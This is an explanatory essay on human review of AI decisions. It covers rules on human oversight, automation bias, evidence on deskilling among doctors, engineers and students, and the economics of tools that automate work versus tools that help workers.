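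These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Of the five things the warehouse manager needs, Article 14 mainly helps with information and the technical ability to refuse. A designer can't give her an extra hour per case or a boss who welcomes disagreement. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong.

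California has taken a different approach to firing and discipline with the "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, which its governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law's main requirement is that, from July 2027, a person must corroborate the result when an employer relies primarily on software to dismiss or discipline someone. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on software and whom to contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the software used.

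This requires the reviewer to have a reason to approve, so a signature alone is not enough, and silence or lack of time no longer counts as agreement. But she could still make the same mistake as the software if she uses the same data. If she checks only the record of boxes packed, she will confirm that the worker packed too few. She would have to talk to him to learn about his injury.

Enforcement may also be weak. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation, among other remedies. A careful investigation may cost more than that penalty. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, but the final one leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Unions can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement. The act is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which covered nearly all employment decisions,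 including hiring and promotion. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

### How blame changes what reviewers do

Legal liability could encourage a reviewer either to check an AI's advice or to approve it without checking. If a doctor expects to be sued only when she rejects the AI's advice and the patient comes to harm, approving everything is safest for her. If she expects to be sued for following bad advice, she has more reason to check it, but also more reason to order unnecessary tests.

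A reviewer who wants to avoid blame might well approve all 1,000 recommendations in the example, because the 29 errors she introduces are clearly hers, but she can share the blame for the other 8 with the software. Approving everything is even safer for her if the company investigates only overrides. In a moral crumple zone, however, she may expect to take the blame for the software's errors as well, which gives her a reason not to approve everything.

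There is little direct evidence on how liability affects professionals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the design of the screen. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that workers with reason to worry about their reputation followed AI recommendations less. The difference was as large as if they had overruled 14 per cent of the recommendations that other workers accepted. They may have wanted to show that they could think for themselves, but they didn't necessarily overrule the right recommendations. Neither result shows how doctors behave when they could lose a lawsuit. A hospital that makes doctors more accountable should therefore measure wrongful overrides as well as missed errors.

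### What helps, and what it costs

A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced overreliance. The record also lets the organisation see whether the AI improved her answers. But she has to do the whole task for every case, so the software saves her little time. She may also hold on to her own answer too firmly. The physicians who used CORA answered first, then rejected its advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and it was right. Answering first also didn't protect them when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer.

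*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained planted errors. To prompt them to think again, the trial also showed half the physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, with a traffic light and a score for how reliable its advice seemed in each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

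The trial tested both prompts together, so it doesn't show whether one would have been enough. The traffic light came from three other AI models, and if all the models make the same mistake, a green light could make a physician less careful than no light at all. People may also learn to click past a prompt that appears on every case.

A simpler measure is to make checking easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Explanations can also reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A link to the exact sentence in a patient's record is therefore likely to be more useful than a paragraph of fluent reasoning.

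**Planted errors.** An organisation can plant wrong recommendations and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. The physician trials used planted errors to measure automation bias, but did not test whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful over time. The measurement is still valuable, because an organisation otherwise rarely learns about the errors its reviewers miss.

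A precise measurement takes many cases. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 42 to 75 per cent. The organisation also has to stop every planted error from taking effect, and reviewers may resent the test. If they start to expect errors everywhere, they may override more correct recommendations, so the organisation has to measure how often that happens too.

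Reviewers with fewer cases have more time for each, but the evidence that this reduces automation bias is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct assessment about 7 per cent of the time, with or without time pressure, though time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors larger. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about 33 hours at two minutes each and 167 hours at ten, so the longer reviews would require five times as many reviewers. An organisation that can't afford them could have people review only the cases where they are most likely to help and let the software decide the rest, as in learning to defer. This would at least make it clear which decisions a person had made.

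Some agencies require a supervisor to approve overrides, a practice Green lists among those researchers should evaluate. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer overrides about 41, 12 of them rightly and 29 wrongly. If a colleague checked only those 41 and decided 80 per cent of them correctly, about 16 errors would remain, fewer than the 20 the software makes by itself. This would take far less work than having two people review everything. But a reviewer who has to justify every override and no approvals may soon stop overriding. The organisation could reduce that danger by also asking her to give reasons for a random sample of her approvals.

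All of these measures depend on the reviewer's ability to recognise a wrong recommendation when she has the time and the evidence. She may lose that ability if she rarely does the task herself.

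## Do people lose the skills that their judgement depends on?

A doctor who seldom reads scans without AI may get worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. A trainee who has had AI from the start may never become good at reading scans without it, which is called never-skilling. Both may also pick up the AI's mistakes and repeat them when they work without it, which is called mis-skilling.

Deskilling and never-skilling call for different tests. To detect deskilling, researchers compare a person's unaided performance before and after she has used the tool. That comparison can miss never-skilling, because trainees usually improve anyway. Suppose a trainee reads 50 scans in 100 correctly at the start of a year with AI and 65 at the end, both times without help. If she would have reached 75 by training without AI, she now reads 10 fewer correctly than she could have. Researchers could detect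 that shortfall only by comparing her with similar trainees who learned without AI.

Mis-skilling affects which cases a person gets wrong, but may not change how many. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified images in a mock medical task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When they later worked without it, they tended to make the same errors. In the example of a hundred scans, the doctor and the AI both got the same 5 wrong, so together they could get at most 95 right. If she picked up the AI's habits, she could still get 80 right alone but share 12 errors with the AI, which would lower their maximum together to 88.

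### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can weaken the people who are supposed to back it up. She wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can, then leave the operator to watch the system and take over when something goes wrong. Her argument has four steps:

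1. People keep a skill by using it, so an expert who has only watched for months may no longer be an expert.
2. She has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than running it on an ordinary day.
3. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors will not have done so.
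4. The more reliable the system, the less practice its operators get. The best systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

Learning to defer, in which an AI decides most cases and passes the rest to a person, fits this description closely. In the earlier example, the doctor read only 20 of the hundred scans, and the number of right answers rose from 85 to 90. If lack of practice made her get five more of those 20 wrong, the number would fall back to 85.

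The argument assumes that routine cases prepare people for hard ones. That seems likely for reading scans, since a doctor has to know what healthy tissue looks like before she can notice something odd. But AI could also give her more practice at hard cases, for example by handling the easy scans for ten hospitals and sending her the difficult ones from all ten. Much depends on whether an employer uses the time saved to give her more hard cases or to employ fewer doctors.

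### Experienced doctors in Poland

Four Polish colonoscopy centres began using polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. They were in a trial that turned the software on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the centres had the software.

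The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, with the software off, the figure was 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

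The software is still not the only possible cause, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of other changes at the same time. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length.

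The detection rate can change when the mix of patients changes, even if the doctors' skill stays the same. In this study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. If the share of older patients had fallen from 60 to 31 per cent, that alone would have lowered the overall rate by 6 percentage points.

The patients' ages did not change nearly that much, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why 35 per cent of the earlier patients and 40 per cent of the later ones had come for an examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether busier doctors were rushing. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

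Another of the study's figures is hard to interpret. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any software, though chance could explain the difference. Software of this kind usually raises detection. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

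Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest it may affect other research too. If doctors in a trial's comparison group use AI on other days and have become worse without it, the trial will overstate how much AI helps.

Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively, and might recover as soon as she realised it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths.

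### What happened in Norway when the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Unlike that study, this one was planned in advance. It covered the periods before the doctors used detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

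| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. The rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's average.

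Performance may have changed even though the result isn't significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent or a rise to about 31. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that the trial had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. The standard formula gives that figure only if both groups are analysed together. It gives about 70 per cent for the experienced doctors alone and less than 50 per cent for the others, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

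The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. Without the software, the less experienced doctors might have improved between their first and last examinations, which were on average about two years apart. If so, their flat results could hide some never-skilling.

Still, this is evidence against large, lasting deskilling, and it may not contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. And the software made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even when it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough for its removal to matter.

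Other colonoscopy research is mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after they began to use AI software, and found no decline in their performance when the software was off. A letter about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality than doctors who trained without it, but it looked back at the records of only six doctors.

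Deskilling is probably a greater danger under automation, where a tool does the whole task, than under augmentation, where it helps a person do the task. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The Polish and Norwegian doctors, by contrast, still examined every patient themselves.

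### Engineers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested never-skilling in a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic. The participants were 52 software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

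Anthropic reports that engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 marks out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17.) So the engineers who used AI learned less on average. They also finished about two minutes sooner, but chance could explain that difference.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that people who review AI-written code especially need. Engineers without AI had made more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

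Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted those with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | Engineers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
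| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The groups in the first and fourth rows both let AI write the code, but the fourth-row group then asked questions about it. That group scored much higher, though it had only two people. The engineers also chose how to use the assistant, and the stronger ones may have asked better questions. The 12 engineers in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, close to the average for those who had no AI. On these figures, engineers who used AI carefully avoided the loss but did not clearly learn more than those who worked without it.

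### A chatbot that gives hints

To find out whether a tool's design matters, researchers have to assign different tools at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only their textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

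*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises the results. Each figure compares students who had a chatbot with students who had none.

| | Practice problems, with the chatbot | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable difference |

For instance, if students without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot would average about 50. Anyone who looked only at the practice problems would have concluded that the chatbot users were learning faster. Bastani and colleagues think these students used the chatbot as a crutch.

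The hints prevented most or all of the harm. However, students who had them did far better in practice but no better in the exam, so even a well-designed tool can make people look more capable than they have become. Psychologists distinguish performance (how well someone does during practice) from learning (what remains later). Practice that feels difficult often leads to more lasting learning, so a tool that removes the difficulty may also remove some of the learning.

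### A bad quiz today and a lasting loss

The engineers took their quiz minutes after they finished coding. They had never used Trio before, so they had no skill in it to lose. Their scores show that they learned less in one session, but they might have caught up the following week. Finding a lasting loss would take a later test.

Trials with delayed tests have produced conflicting results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while they studied scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it. A smaller gain remained a week later. The students with AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which could have inflated the initial gain. Fan reports 211 participants and says the gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had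 used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

Fan also describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

How people used the AI may explain much of this disagreement. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people in total, AI improved immediate results but lowered people's later performance without it by about 0.4 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Participants' aims may matter too. Shen and Tamkin had told their engineers to work as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to let AI write the code.

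All these trials are short. Evidence over longer periods comes from records of ordinary use, which have the same weakness as the Polish study. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on the kinds of problem ChatGPT could answer after its release. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones, where they could have used AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer groups of users practised differently from older ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but does not claim to show that AI caused the difference.

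A convincing test of lasting deskilling would start with people who already had the skill and randomly assign half of them to work with AI for a year or more. Everyone would then work without AI, and the researchers would test them at the start of that period and again after a few weeks of practice. If the AI group did worse on the first test but caught up by the second, its loss of skill would have been temporary.

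### Skills that deserve to lapse

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few of us can use a slide rule, and satellite navigation has made drivers worse at finding their own way. It would be foolish to do everything the hard way in case a machine breaks down.

Surgery is a more serious example. Since the 1990s, surgeons have removed most gallbladders by keyhole surgery, using a camera and long instruments through small cuts instead of opening the abdomen. Younger surgeons have therefore done far fewer open operations than their teachers had. But patients recover faster from keyhole surgery, so hardly anyone would choose open surgery just to keep the surgeon in practice.

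Surgeons still need the old skill. In a few per cent of these operations, the surgeon finds heavy bleeding or can't make out the anatomy, and has to switch to open surgery. She then needs the skill she has practised least, for a patient who is harder to operate on than most, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A hospital can keep a colleague with more experience of open surgery on call, so that not every surgeon needs to be equally good at it.

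Keyhole surgery is also an imperfect comparison for AI, because it replaced one human skill with another, and a surgeon who uses it still sees and handles living organs every week. Software that reads scans by itself leaves the doctor with less practice of any kind.

### Which skills to keep

When deciding whether a skill is worth the effort of keeping, it can help to ask whether someone needs it to check the tool, to act when the tool fails, or to know what to want.

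| Skill | To check the tool? | To act when it fails? | To know what to want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting results from different studies to one scale | A few spot checks are enough | The work can usually wait | No |
| Finding polyps without software | Yes, to notice those it misses | Yes, the patient is already on the table | No |
| Open gallbladder surgery | No | Yes, though another surgeon could do it | No |
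| Finding out what a frail patient fears most | Yes, if AI suggests her treatment | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes the work that took Licklider several hours before he could compare his six experiments. People could reasonably let that skill lapse. A skill with even one clear "yes" is worth maintaining in at least some people, though not necessarily in everyone.

A doctor can easily check a place that the software has marked, but to find a polyp it has not marked, she has to search the whole bowel wall as if she had no software. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. These readers still had the skill, since they could find the cancers when they worked alone, but they failed to use it when the AI was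 there. A reader who had lost the skill would have no way to do better.

Whether people can act when a tool fails depends on how much time they have. Accountants whose software stops working can spend a week relearning what they have forgotten, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have only seconds to act.

People may lose the experience they need to judge how much each outcome matters. In the biopsy example, a missed cancer was treated as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A doctor who has cared for patients after both kinds of mistake has some idea of what that ratio means for patients. If AI took over the follow-up as well as the scans, later doctors could still do the arithmetic but might have less basis for choosing the ratio. This loss is plausible but hard to measure, and the trials of colonoscopy, coding and maths did not measure it.

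### What might preserve them

Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Several ideas are promising, though some have more evidence than others.

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool. Bainbridge recommended this, along with training on simulators. Airlines have the longest experience with such practice. In 2013, after finding an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed.

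Flying by hand may not preserve everything a pilot needs, though. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the plane and scan the instruments well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. A pilot may therefore preserve more of her skill by following the flight closely and predicting what the autopilot will do than by steering for a few minutes before landing. But the study was small, and the association doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the worse performance.

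In the Polish study, doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without the software after it was introduced. That is far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, yet detection in those examinations fell. If the software caused the decline, practice alone did not prevent it. The doctors may also have needed to know that they were finding less.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals audit how well clinicians perform without AI, an idea that still needs testing. Ordinary records would be too slow to reveal a decline in one doctor. To have an 80 per cent chance of identifying a fall in her detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 800 of her unaided examinations from before AI was introduced and 800 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could instead pool the results of a whole department,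 or test each doctor on recorded examinations in which it already knows where the polyps are.

The best evidence favours tools that make learners attempt the work themselves, such as the hint-giving chatbot in Turkey. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. AI assessed their attempts and guided them, but did none of the task for them. The participants improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures.

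Leaving learners to do more of the thinking does not always help. A semester-long trial with 329 students compared kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds that students revised it were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. A combination of the two worked best. Beginners may not know enough to act on a question such as "what could you improve?" (The researchers measured whether students revised, which is not the same as what they learned.)

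A tool that withholds answers also works only if people can't easily get them elsewhere. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions. These were paid volunteers in a study that lasted about an hour, and a junior engineer with a deadline has a stronger reason to ask for the answer. Her employer may not object, because practising without AI would slow her work now, and she may have moved to another firm by the time the skill becomes useful.

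## Will firms choose tools that help people over tools that replace them?

When a firm chooses between a tool that helps its staff and one that takes over their work, it compares its own costs and revenues. These leave out much of the effect on workers, customers and other firms.

### How automation changes the demand for people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that firms give to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. In their model, automation moves tasks from people to machines. That directly reduces the need for people, but it also makes the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it and the firm may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that people do better than machines also raise the demand for people.

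Suppose a hospital reports on 1,000 scans a month, and each takes a radiologist an hour. Software then takes over part of the work, leaving the radiologist 36 minutes per scan. If the number of scans stays the same, the hospital needs only 600 radiologist hours a month. It would have to do about 1,667 scans a month to keep all its radiologists busy. But suppose the software also makes a new task worthwhile, such as discussing with each patient how similar cases turned out, which takes a radiologist 12 minutes. Then 1,250 scans a month would be enough to keep them all busy.

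A better tool for a task that people still do can raise or lower demand for those workers. A hospital whose radiologists start reading scans twice as fast needs more radiologists only if the number of scans more than doubles.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs are not always good ones. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where the work is quick to learn and the pay is low. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes research in which new kinds of work paid more because they required scarce expertise.

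### Which tasks disappear

Automation can also raise or lower the pay of people who stay in a job. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that this depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than the old job did.

Suppose a job consists of four equally long tasks that need expertise rated 8, 8, 2 and 2, an average of 5. A machine that takes over any one task does a quarter of the work, but the effect on pay depends on which task it takes. If it takes an easy one, the average rises to 6. Fewer people can do the job now, so those who can will earn more. If it takes a hard one, the average falls to 4. More people can do the job, so pay falls, although employment may grow.

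Bookkeepers and accounting clerks, for example, needed more expertise as computers took over many of their tasks between 1980 and 2018. According to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, their numbers fell by a third, while their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 per cent. Those who remained benefited, but the wage figure excludes those who had left. If less skilled bookkeepers were more likely to leave, that alone would have raised the average wage.

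The opposite happened in taxi driving as ride-hailing apps made the job easier to enter. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. Their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average.

### The Turing trap

Pay also depends on how easily an employer can do without someone. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that workers whose knowledge a firm needs can demand a share of its profits and a say in its decisions. If the firm can put that knowledge into software that it owns and can copy, the workers lose their bargaining power. A government could still tax the owners and share out the money, but people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position if the owners later wanted to stop paying. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing trap, after Alan Turing's proposal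 to test machines by whether they could pass for people in conversation.

He also argues that machines that imitate people create less value than machines that help people do new things. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines to do all the work done in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still only clay pots, horse-drawn carts and doctors who bled their patients.

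Brynjolfsson thinks several groups have reasons to favour tools that replace people, even if augmentation creates more value. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers can automate one task without reorganising the rest of the firm, and can easily measure the saving. Lawmakers, at least in the United States, tax work more heavily than capital.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and "empirically undertested". One of Brynjolfsson's own examples shows the difficulty. He counts Amazon's online bookshop as augmentation because it gave readers a far wider choice instead of just replacing cashiers with robots, but a bookseller whose shop closed might see it as replacement.

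### What would make AI "pro-worker"?

Acemoglu and colleagues try to be more precise. They call a technology pro-worker if it increases the value of human expertise by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance:

- An "automator" gives such detailed instructions that anyone with a screwdriver can follow them. A person still does the repairs, but airlines no longer need to pay for a certified mechanic's expertise.
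- An assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then deal with harder faults.
- A simulator teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that needs new expertise.

Even the assistant could hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices compete with them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider only one of their five kinds of technology unambiguously pro-worker.

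| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Improves workers at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | May rise or fall |
| Improves existing machines | A faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert people do experts' tasks | Device that measures oxygen in the blood | May rise for newcomers and fall for experts |
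| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks that someone has to plan and install | Rises |

They believe firms invest too little in pro-worker AI, partly because owners care about their own share of the income as well as its total. Suppose a factory earns 100. Its workers are hard to replace, so they get 60 and the owners get 40. An automated line would earn only 95, but its workers would be easier to replace, so they would have to accept 45. The owners would get 50, so they would choose the automated line even though it earns less in total.

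Acemoglu and colleagues also blame AI companies, which already know how to build and sell automation. They add that for many researchers, the field's highest goal is a machine that outdoes people at everything. They admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how investment is split between the two kinds of AI, and that their own evidence is anecdotal.

Their case for collaboration also rests on AI's limits. They argue that a tool working alone has to be right nearly every time, while a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes. That is true only if the expert catches enough of the mistakes, and the doctors who were given deliberately flawed advice often didn't. The argument also gets weaker as machines improve, as does Licklider's case for partnership.

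### One worker's assistant is another's replacement

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, finds a contradiction in the definition. Expertise earns high pay partly because it is scarce, but a tool that expands what people can do often makes expertise less scarce. Universal schooling ended the premium that people once earned for being able to read, yet hardly anyone would call schools bad for workers. Gans, who also co-wrote the model of prediction and judgement, adds that nobody can reliably predict how a tool will affect workers.

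Acemoglu and colleagues' own example of this is Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and uses a camera to check the results. The researchers consider it potentially pro-worker because its designers want to make cleaners more independent. They guess that its technology differs little from that of Amazon Flex, an app that hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion in the same way.

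A tool can help one person and replace another at the same time. A senior lawyer who drafts a contract with AI may still make every decision, and make better decisions than before. The junior lawyer who would have written the first draft no longer has that work. Whether this counts as augmentation or automation depends on whether we look at the senior lawyer's decisions or the junior lawyer's tasks.

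Steering firms away from automation can also leave customers worse off. If software could read simple scans by itself, the price of a scan might fall from 50 to 10. A rule that a radiologist must read every scan would protect radiologists' pay, but patients who could afford 10 and not 50 would go without. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation brings such benefits. For example, people with diabetes can now measure their own blood sugar, which used to take an expert.

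Gans therefore wants anyone who proposes to steer AI to identify costs or benefits that market prices leave out, as economists did when they showed that users of fossil fuels did not pay for their pollution. Training may well be one of the things that prices leave out.

### Who pays to train the next expert?

Suppose a law firm can give its routine drafting to either a trainee or AI. Using AI saves the firm 20 after counting the trainee's pay, the time spent teaching her and the value of her work. If the firm trains her, her expertise will later be worth 50, but she has only a 30% chance of staying.

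| | To the firm | To society |
|---|---|---|
| Saved now by using AI | 20 | 20 |
| Expected later value of training her | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 50 |
| Net result of training her | Loses 5 | Gains 30 |

The firm uses AI, and society gives up 50 to save 20. A firm can't avoid the problem for long by hiring experts from its rivals, because the rivals are making the same calculation.

The example depends on several assumptions:

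- The 50 is in today's money and is what her expertise adds wherever she works, beyond what she would have produced without the training.
- Her first employer gets all of that value if she stays and none if she leaves.
- Nobody else will train her.
- AI will not be able to do the expert's work by the time she qualifies.

The last assumption is the least certain. If AI will soon do most of what experts do, her training may be worth only 15 to society, and the firm is right not to provide it. But AI could also make experts more productive. If that makes her expertise worth 80, the firm expects to gain 24 and trains her.

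The trainee could solve the problem by accepting lower pay. If she takes 6 less while she learns, AI saves the firm only 14, which is less than the 15 it expects from training her. She has reason to agree if other employers will pay her more once she is qualified. But a minimum wage law may prevent the pay cut, and Brynjolfsson notes that workers often lack the cash or credit to invest in their own skills.

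A contract could also help. If it raised her probability of staying to more than 0.4, the firm would expect more than 20 from training her. Or she could agree to repay 10 if she left, and the firm would then expect 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22. But a contract like this could also keep her in a job with a bad employer.

### Models of lost training

Firms had this problem long before AI, but trainees used to cover much of the cost of their training by doing routine work. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo base their 2025 theory of apprenticeship on this exchange. In their model, AI can end apprenticeships by doing the routine work more cheaply, but apprenticeships can survive if AI also raises the value of expertise enough. In the example, they end if an expert is worth 50 and survive if an expert is worth 80.

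In Enrique Ide's 2025 model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but fewer young people learn from experienced colleagues, which can slow growth later.

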